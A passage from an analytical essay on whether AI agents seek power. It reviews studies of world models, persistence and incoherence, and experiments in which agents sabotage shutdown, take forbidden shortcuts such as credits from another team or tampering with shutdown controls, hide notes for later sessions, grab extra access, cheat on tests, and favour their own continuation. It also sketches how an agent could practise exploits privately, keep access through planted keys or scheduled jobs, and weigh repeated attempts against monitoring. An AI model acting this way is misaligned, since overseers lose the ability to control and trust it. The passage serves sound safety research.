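A network may also learn only as much about its setting as its training task requires. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravity. In the board game Othello, networks that got the position of the pieces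 wrong often still got the legal moves right. The cost-cutting agent might similarly keep track of its permissions, because its work depends on them, but not of who granted them or why.

These were small networks, each trained on one kind of data. The 2024 study also tested GPT-4 on logic puzzles about seating arrangements. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but often responded differently to two sets of clues that meant the same thing. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) continues this line of work with sequences chosen to expose a model's errors.

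The best systems of late 2026 do much better at modelling unfamiliar settings, at least small ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions and no stated goal. A player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, several systems had nearly perfect scores. Others did almost as well on the still puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but could hardly play the games:

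| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (still puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 2.6% |

Some of these gaps may come from the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software kept its reasoning and condensed long histories.

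An agent can thus seem not to understand its surroundings when the actual problem is that it forgets what it has found out. A company that relied on such an agent not to notice useful permissions could lose that protection by changing two settings. This kind of skill also doesn't require a model that only a large company can run. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an open-source, offline system won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent.

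ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own. When it could also run code, it wrote one program to predict how patrols would move in a maze and another to check those predictions against what happened. An agent that can do this could probably work out what an unfamiliar password opens and how that would help with its task.

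But the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity of the real world. Players can also experiment with little risk, since they can often undo a move if they dislike the result. The cost-cutting agent can safely test a new schedule in the same way, but if it takes administrator rights to see how a manager reacts, it can't make the manager forget afterwards.

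### Instrumental reasoning and models of other people

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, come closer to measuring recognition itself. In this August 2026 study, they took about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks and had two AI models rate how much each question demanded of various abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then estimated six systems' abilities from which questions each system got right. These are the averages:

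| Ability | Estimated level |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 |
| Language | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (past events) | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 |

"Instrumental reasoning" here means understanding causes and seeing what role an object, a person or a piece of information could play in achieving a goal. It doesn't mean reasoning about power, but it is very close to the ability an agent needs to recognize that a password or an ally would be useful.

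The estimates rest on an assumption about how abilities combine. For each of the *K* abilities that a question requires, the researchers subtract the demand $d_k$ from the system's level $c_k$ to get a margin $m_k$. The system's log-odds of answering correctly are then

$$z = \alpha - \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-m_k}\right)$$

where α is a constant. This formula gives the weakest ability the most influence. Suppose a question demands level 2 in both social cognition and instrumental reasoning, as a question about whose goodwill would help with a budget might. For an average system in the study, the margins are 2.08 and −0.78. If α is 0, the chance of success is 46 percent. If strength in one ability could fully offset weakness in the other, so that only the average margin mattered, it would be 66 percent.

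The ranking is less certain than it looks. Systems correctly answered 56.8 percent of the questions that required instrumental reasoning and 59.0 percent of those that required factual memory. These figures are close largely because almost every question required both abilities, so the large difference in estimated levels comes from the statistical model. When Prunty and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems whose true abilities they knew, it estimated instrumental reasoning less accurately than any other ability. They also warn that level 4 in one ability need not be as demanding as level 4 in another.

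The study also covers some fairly weak systems, such as GPT-4o-mini. The strongest system in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 4.25 in action planning, while the next best scored 2.37. Together with the ARC-AGI-3 results, this suggests that planning was improving quickly in the best models, though Prunty and colleagues found that instrumental reasoning was still among the weakest abilities of even the Gemini 3 models.

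The high score for social cognition seems to conflict with the description of the cost-cutting agent, which is bad at predicting people. Many of the questions about people came from tests of whether a model can follow what characters in a short story believe or feel. Prunty and colleagues note that a model might pass such tests by matching them to similar ones in its training data. Even a model that understands the stories is given most of the relevant facts in the text. To predict a manager's reaction to a strange login, an agent would have to know what the manager already suspects and how the last incident ended, and perhaps nobody has written this down. An agent could therefore understand people in general and still be bad at predicting the people around it.

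### Models of its own abilities

An agent also needs to know which plans it can carry out, and success on familiar tasks can hide how little it knows about this. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. On 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards, the model's solution matched its teacher's exactly. But it failed on a board one move away from being solved and on one that was already solved. Both times, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It had given its first wrong move on each board a probability of more than 97 percent.

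The model had hardly ever seen an easy board, because only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. If Bhatia had checked its confidence only on random boards, it would have looked almost perfect.

The same could happen with an agent's estimates of its own success. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 95 percent chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks. This estimate is correct for 990 familiar tasks, but its true chance on the 10 unfamiliar ones is only 40 percent. Its overall success rate is then about 94.5 percent, so its estimates seem accurate even though they are 55 percentage points too high on the unfamiliar tasks. A plan to take power would probably be an unfamiliar task.

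This is only weak evidence about leading models. Bhatia's model was tiny, and the probability it gave to a move is not a forecast of whether it would solve the puzzle. In the profile study, Prunty and colleagues merged metacognition, the ability to assess one's own thinking and performance, with working memory, flexibility and pattern recognition, because the same questions tended to require all four. The two Gemini 3 models score about 5 on this combined ability, which doesn't show how well they judge their own chances of success.

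In a more practical example, Epoch's test of office work, GPT-6 Astra spoiled part of its own experiment and then reported the resulting failures as a finding about other models. An agent that doesn't notice errors it has already made may well fail to predict them.

### Power-seeking without recognition

An agent might also seek power without noticing that power is useful. Suppose that during training, the cost-cutting agent finished more jobs when it asked for broad permissions. Training would then strengthen whatever made it ask, even if the agent never reasoned about what permissions are for.

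Carlsmith thinks reinforcement could also lead an AI to value power for its own sake, but regards this as an important departure from the usual argument. A claim about learned habits or values requires evidence about what the particular kind of training teaches.

Models could also copy power-seeking from human text, which is full of people who seek promotions, protect their budgets and win allies. The cost-cutting agent might send the finance director a flattering message because people in its training text do so, without being able to predict how this director will react. Copying could therefore lead an agent to seek power even in the areas where its world model is worst.

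An agent that values power for its own sake still has to recognise power when it comes across it, and can plan how to get it. An agent that only repeats learned steps needs to do neither. It should therefore behave differently from an agent that reasons about power when the situation is unfamiliar:

| Situation | Agent that reasons about power | Agent that repeats learned steps |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of access would help | Works out that it would help, and may take it | Ignores it unless it resembles something from training |
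| A familiar kind of access would not help | Leaves it alone | Takes it anyway |
| The usual route is blocked | Looks for another | Gets stuck or makes mistakes |
| The agent has a new goal | Seeks whatever power serves that goal | Takes the same steps as before |
| Getting caught is much more likely | Holds back, if it can foresee this | Carries on |

The small networks show two of the behaviours in the last column. The one trained on shortest routes got lost after a few detours, and Bhatia's model kept moving tiles on a board that was already solved. Similarly, an agent that habitually collects passwords might keep collecting them after its work was done.

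The difference is harder to see when training is more varied. The network trained on random routes also learned by predicting the next turn, but it could cope when half of its turns were replaced. *General agents contain world models* implies that any agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate model of its environment, however it learned to act. An uneven agent may therefore reason about power in areas where its training was broad and act from habit elsewhere. The cost-cutting agent might work out for itself why it needs a certain permission, but approach managers only in ways it has copied.

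An agent acting from habit seems less likely than one that reasons to complete a long, original plan against people who resist, because each step would have to resemble something it had learned. But it may also be harder to deter. For example, it may ignore a visible alarm, which should discourage an agent that understands what alarms are for.

To tell whether an agent seeks power from habit or because it notices that power is useful, we would have to change whether power is useful and see whether the behaviour changes too. Counting how often agents seek power isn't enough. For example, the company could leave the same administrator's password where the agent will find it during two jobs. In one job, the password gives access to machines that the agent could shut down to save money. In the other, it gives access to machines that the agent knows the company will scrap that evening. If the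 agent takes the password equally often in both jobs, it is probably acting from habit.

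## Whether an agent that lacks persistence pursues power

An agent can know exactly which permissions would help it and still never get them, because it can't keep working towards one thing for long enough. When the cost-cutting agent's six-week migration stalls in the third week, any of three faults could be responsible:

- **Accumulated errors:** the agent is still trying to finish the migration, but a mistake in the second week has spoiled everything it built afterwards.
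- **Forgetting:** the agent has lost track of which machines it has moved, or why it was moving them.
- **Inconsistent aims:** on some runs the agent tries to cut the bill, while on others it tidies the code or tries to please whoever wrote to it last.

An agent that makes mistakes or forgets things can still have a stable goal, and so a reason to seek power, even if its attempts usually fail. If an agent's aims change from run to run, it may have no lasting goal that power would help it achieve.

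Forgetting can also make an agent more dangerous. Suppose the company told the agent in the first week to ask before using administrator rights. By the third week it may remember the migration but not the instruction.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

The most direct attempt to measure inconsistency is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether AI models go wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving like a "hot mess" that pursues no goal in particular. They gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

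$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance's share of the total error over a set of questions $q_i$:

$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

A model that makes exactly the same mistakes every time scores 0. A model whose mistakes average out completely scores 1.

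Suppose a programming task has two automatic tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One model always passes the first test and always fails the second. Another passes each test half the time. Both have an average squared error of 0.5 per test. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model's average result on each test is 0.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5.

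The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, all well behind the best systems of late 2026. The tasks included general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

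In every setting, incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were correct about as often. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On some questions, a long argument may make more wrong answers plausible than a short one can. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

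The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were slightly less consistent, but that trend was noisy.

The researchers also ran a synthetic experiment with a known goal. They wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by moving downhill in steps of a fixed length. They then trained small networks of different sizes to predict the program's next step, and had each network move by following its own predictions. Incoherence rose as the networks took more steps. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry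 out a long sequence of steps.

From these results they predict that capable AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake, where they worry that bias could come to dominate as models improve.

### Whether inconsistent answers mean there is no goal

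RobertM, a LessWrong writer, responded sharply to the prediction. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of a system's error that is random is weak evidence of whether the system has goals. A system that rarely errs can still score close to 1 if its few errors are random.

The programming measure shows how this happens. If a model passes a test with probability *q*, its error is $1-q$, its squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$. Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of exactly *q*. A model whose pass rate rises from 50 to 90 percent therefore becomes more "incoherent" by this measure, though most people would say it had become more dependable. The same arithmetic would tend to make harder tasks look *less* incoherent, so it can't explain why incoherence rises with length. The rise with length is the more solid finding, and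 even RobertM accepts that the paper could have reported it.

RobertM also argues that the synthetic experiment confuses inability with propensity. The small networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming elsewhere. This seems right, and it means the experiment mostly measures accumulated errors. In a comment on the post, a coauthor of the paper agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency".

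Sohl-Dickstein, another of the authors, defended the main argument. If a model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is unlikely to be the same across copies or over time. He also expects measured trends in small systems to predict the errors of superintelligent ones better than thought experiments do.

But the study measures whether results vary, which they can do a great deal while the goal stays the same. Suppose the cost-cutting agent wants administrator rights on every run. On Monday it guesses a password and fails. On Tuesday it asks an engineer, who says yes, and on Wednesday it crashes a server while trying to exploit a bug. Someone who compared only the final state of the servers would find three unrelated outcomes. To tell whether the agent had a stable aim, we would have to check what it was trying to do in each run and whether it returned to the same aim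 after a setback.

Goals can also be stable within a run but vary between runs. If an agent pursues power from start to finish in one run out of 100, it is very inconsistent across runs, but a company that starts 1,000 runs a year should still expect about ten power-seeking runs. Sohl-Dickstein's point matters more for plans that need many runs or copies to cooperate, since a run with the goal of tidying code won't continue a power-seeking run's plan.

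Sonnet 4's varying answers about disconnection are some evidence that it had no firm view about its own survival. They are weaker evidence about how it would act, because a model can give varying answers to a hypothetical question and still behave much the same when it has a task to finish.

### How long agents can keep going

Accumulated errors are easier to measure than aims. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the plan, its chance of completing 100 steps is

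$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps. Small improvements in reliability matter a lot, since an agent that is 99.9 percent reliable completes 100 steps 90 percent of the time and has a 50 percent chance of completing about 693 steps.

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to get a typical human completion time for each task. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

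The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish faster than people do. A task must also be a single, connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, but debugging a complex system might count as a long task if each repair reveals a new problem.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file for models released up to April 2026. The last column gives their ratio.

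| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

If accumulated errors were the only problem, and an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, the ratio would be $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8$, or about 3.1. All the measured ratios are higher. The estimates are rough (the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's longer horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours), but the pattern suggests that agents also fail many fairly short tasks for another reason, probably because the tasks need something they can't do.

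METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks close to its 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A short horizon therefore doesn't necessarily indicate weak persistence.

By November 2026 the best agents were well past the models in the table. That month METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable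 results.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doublings also don't all represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

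Progress is also slower on work without a clear test of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A long attempt to gain power inside a company would involve a lot of such work. The agent might spend weeks trying to win over a manager without any sign of whether it was succeeding.

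Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in early 2025, comes closer to testing persistence in isolation. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business, where it orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Each decision is easy, but each run requires a great many. The best models of the time made a profit on most runs, yet every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't. One decided that it had closed the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

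In these collapses, earlier errors seem to have led to later ones. Simple forgetting was probably not the main cause, because the collapses didn't cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), where models received the full plan and all the facts they needed and only had to execute the plan. Models became more likely to make a mistake when their record of the task already contained mistakes, and making them larger didn't fix this. Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, so this weakness was already receding in 2025. The simple calculation with 99 percent per step therefore overestimates the reliability of some agents and underestimates that of agents that notice and repair their errors.

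### Trying again

An agent that completes a plan only 37 percent of the time can compensate by trying repeatedly. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.63^{10}$, or about 99 percent.

Coding suits this approach because a failed program does little harm and the agent can run tests to find out which of its ten versions works. If it couldn't tell, it would have to pick one at random, and its chance of success would fall back to 37 percent.

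The attempts also have to be independent, and METR's results for GPT-5 show that they often aren't. Suppose an agent always succeeds at a third of its tasks, always fails at a third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. It succeeds half the time on a single try. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50 percent chance of success, ten attempts per task would raise the success rate to 99.9 percent. This agent would reach only about 67 percent, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it can't do.

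Averaging has a similar limit. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If an agent's error starts as 90 percent variance and 10 percent bias, averaging nine answers leaves equal amounts of each. This makes the agent more accurate, but if the variance had been obscuring an unintended tendency, the agent would also show that tendency more consistently.

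Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, since an agent usually can't reset things and start again. An attempt to gain power has the further problem that people may respond. Suppose the cost-cutting agent makes up to ten attempts to take administrator rights, each with a 37 percent chance of success. After a failed attempt, the security team may notice and lock the agent out for good:

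| Chance that the team notices a failed attempt | Chance that the agent eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 37% |

Even fairly unreliable monitoring removes much of the benefit of repeated attempts. It does nothing about an attempt that works the first time.

The agent could avoid some of this risk by practising where nobody is watching. If the company's login system runs on software that anyone can download, the agent can set up its own copy, fail a hundred times in private, and then use only the method that works. It can't practise privately on the finance director. Repetition therefore helps an agent that is strong in code and weak with people mostly with code, where it needs the least help.

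The agent can also divide a plan into parts and check each one. Suppose it splits its 100 steps into ten blocks of ten, tests the result of each block, and can undo and repeat a failed block once. Each block then succeeds 99.1 percent of the time and the whole plan 91 percent of the time, even though the agent is no better at any single step. Again, this works only for steps that the agent can test and undo, which include most of a database migration but not a threat to a supplier.

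### Power that takes one action

An agent can gain some kinds of power with almost no persistence, for example by using an administrator's password left in a configuration file. Deleting the script that would shut it down also takes almost no persistence, and shutdown experiments offer this kind of opportunity. An agent with a 1 percent chance of error per step will complete a one-step plan 99 percent of the time.

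Once an agent that lacks persistence has gained power, it can keep that power more easily if it needs no upkeep. If the cost-cutting agent adds its own key to a server, the key works until someone removes it, even if the agent forgets why it put it there. A scheduled job that renews the agent's permissions every night keeps running after the agent has turned to something else. In both cases the computer system supplies the persistence that the agent lacks. The support of twelve department heads, however, fades unless someone works to maintain it.

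An agent can also take a shortcut instead of making a long effort. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same supporting software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. Its estimated 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR considered neither figure reliable. The gap shows how much further an agent may get by taking something it isn't supposed to have than by doing the work, although cheating on a test is not the same as seeking power. An agent that can't finish long tasks honestly may have more reason than a persistent one to look for shortcuts.

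An agent that lacks persistence can still make many short attempts to gain power. If it takes an exposed password in one run out of 200 on average, there is a 99 percent chance that it will do so at least once in 1,000 runs. Whether these attempts accumulate depends on the agent's goals in each run. A later run with the same goal might find the password that an earlier run left behind and build on it, while a run with a different goal might ignore the password or report it.

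METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It assessed whether the agents that AI companies used internally in early 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

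## How often current AI agents seek power in experiments

According to the power-seeking argument, an agent will take actions that gain it power because the power is useful to it. If the cost-cutting agent took an administrator's password, that alone would not confirm the argument. A manager might have told it to use the password, or it might have been playing a part because the prompt read like fiction about a rogue AI. It might also have misread its instructions and believed it had permission, or taken the password out of habit.

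Researchers can't observe an agent's reasons directly, but they can state its rules clearly, avoid dramatic prompts, and vary whether the action would help with the agent's task, as in the example of the password left in two different jobs. These experiments measure an agent's propensity to seek power, so they are mainly evidence about the third step, pursuit.

### The 2025 dispute over shutdown

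In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported that language models working on simple mathematics problems often sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. This looked like the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being unplugged. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that the models may only have been trying to follow conflicting instructions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites this follow-up as showing that ambiguity and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the sabotage.

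Suppose a company tells an agent to finish every job tonight and also mentions that the server will restart at nine. An agent that delays the restart may think the jobs matter more. The delay could still do damage, but a clear instruction to allow the restart should prevent it. An agent that wanted to keep running to achieve its goal would have a reason to resist even that instruction.

### Shortcuts in office work

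Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their own experiment, published in May 2026, to avoid these problems. They gave agents seven jobs in a simulated workplace, with working tools, policy documents and logs. Each job has an official route and a shortcut, and the prompt never mentions the shortcut.

| Job | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Get a financial audit to pass | Reconcile the accounts and run the official check | Move funds into a restricted reserve |
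| Keep a cloud service within budget | Scale services down and request an extension | Take credits from another team |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request more capacity | Use an account with higher privileges |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Pause if maintenance blocks the rollout | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run that is about to be stopped to cut costs | Export a copy and request more time | Disable the cost or shutdown controls |
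| Finish an analysis before the machine closes down | Request more time and submit with the official tool | Tamper with the shutdown controls |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the internal handover queue | Hide notes for its own future sessions |

The second job is similar to the cost-cutting agent's. Some of the shortcuts are not power-seeking in the usual sense, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say they included these for comparison.

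Each job came in eight variants. Ten models tried every combination three times, which makes 7 × 8 × 10 × 3 = 1,680 runs. A program then checked the files and services to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. It had in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. (The program found 84, and the researchers added two after reading the records.)

That average hides large differences between the variants. The counts below follow from the differences the researchers report, with 210 runs per variant:

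| Variant | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, but someone is watching | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline, but the rule is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
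| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The two variants that permit the shortcut come closest to testing the power-seeking argument, because they differ only in whether the shortcut helps. When it didn't help, the rate at which agents took it fell by 7.6 percentage points, almost to zero. An agent acting purely from habit should have taken it about as often in both variants. The experiment can't show whether usefulness also leads agents to break rules, because no variant has a shortcut that is both forbidden and useless.

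Blocking the official route raised the rate at which agents took the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points, from 4 runs to 37, although the shortcut was just as forbidden as before. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. The agents seem to have responded far more to what the shortcut would achieve than to dramatic language, which is some evidence that they were not just role-playing.

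The 5.1 percent figure averages eight situations that the researchers chose, and in 18 of the 86 cases the agent was allowed to take the shortcut, so the figure does not estimate how often agents break rules at work. In the four variants with a clear ban and a working official route, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0 percent. They had little need for it, since they completed almost 99 percent of the jobs when the official route was open.

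If an agent with uneven capabilities is bad at one part of a job, the official route can fail even when nobody blocks it. For example, the cost-cutting agent might first ask a department head to release some idle machines, but word the request badly and be refused. The agent would then be in much the same position as those in the last row of the table.

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, account for 57 of the 86 cases. They took the shortcut in 17.3 and 16.7 percent of their runs, while the other eight models averaged 2.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the jobs (the budget, the rollout and the analysis) produced 73 of the cases.

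The researchers also had three AI models review the records of all 86 cases, and the review confirmed that the agent had taken a shortcut to do its assigned job in 83 of them. In the other three, the detection program seems to have misread harmless actions. Of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent had tried the official route first in 74 and had opened a document stating the relevant limits in 69. Simple ignorance of the rules therefore can't explain most of the cases, though an agent can open a document without understanding it.

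In one version of the budget job, the official measures left the team 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three worst jobs with the official route blocked. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did stating the specific rule in the prompt. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 7 of 9 runs to none, but Gemini 3 Flash only went from 6 to 4. For some models, much of this behaviour seems to depend on how prominent the rule is.

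### Power beyond the task

In *Instrumental Choices*, the shortcut usually helps the agent finish its job. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, July 2026) tested whether agents gather resources, avoid oversight or resist being stopped beyond what the job requires, which is closer to the classic worry. For example, an agent asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself unrestricted access to the machine.

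The experiment put seven models in charge of a Linux computer. Each model worked through ten administration tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total. The conditions differed in whether the prompt warned the agent that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the automatic tests, and whether it warned that someone would review the work for shortcuts. The agent received both warnings, neither, or one of the two.

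An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40. After correction, the rates for individual models were:

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% |

Even these low figures may overstate how often agents seek power. Azarm and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task, saw the name of the next one in the queue and started on it without instructions, making up the requirements. The judge counted some of this as power-seeking, but it looks more like confusion about what the agent had been asked to do. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average falls to about 0.7 percent.

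The judge may also have missed cases. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks it had passed as harmless and assumed the rest were harmless. If 1 percent of those were power-seeking, the total would rise from 40 cases to about 67. The judge flagged every run in which the researchers had openly told a model to seek power, but those runs were easy to spot.

The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 14 tasks in the condition with no warnings, 7 with the threat alone and 15 in each of the other two conditions. But the threat did change what Claude Opus 4.6 worked on. When its pass rate fell below the limit, it went back to fix tasks it had failed earlier and openly said this was to avoid termination. The agent was preserving itself for an instrumental reason, but it did so by doing its assigned work better.

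Models sought power more often on tasks that took longer, at a rate of 8.7 percent when they needed 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 percent when they needed five or fewer. Longer tasks offer more opportunities, but a constant rate per turn would explain perhaps a four- to sixfold increase, and the actual increase was nearly ninefold. Confusion may explain some of the rest, since the increase was clear within only two models, one of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the increase also fits the effect of the blocked route in *Instrumental Choices*, where agents mostly turned to the shortcut after struggling with the official method.

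Azarm and colleagues also sent agents a security alert telling them to abandon their task, with a code from their original instructions. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of the alerts. Its stated reason was that the alert had arrived as an ordinary user's message and was probably an attempt to trick it. The refusal rate alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how strongly it resists control. The researchers sensibly reported these refusals separately from power-seeking, since taking orders from anyone who claims to be the security team would also be a fault.

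### Advice about their own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., April 2026), which asked models for advice instead of giving them tools, reported much higher figures. It tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The two systems' test scores stayed the same in both versions.

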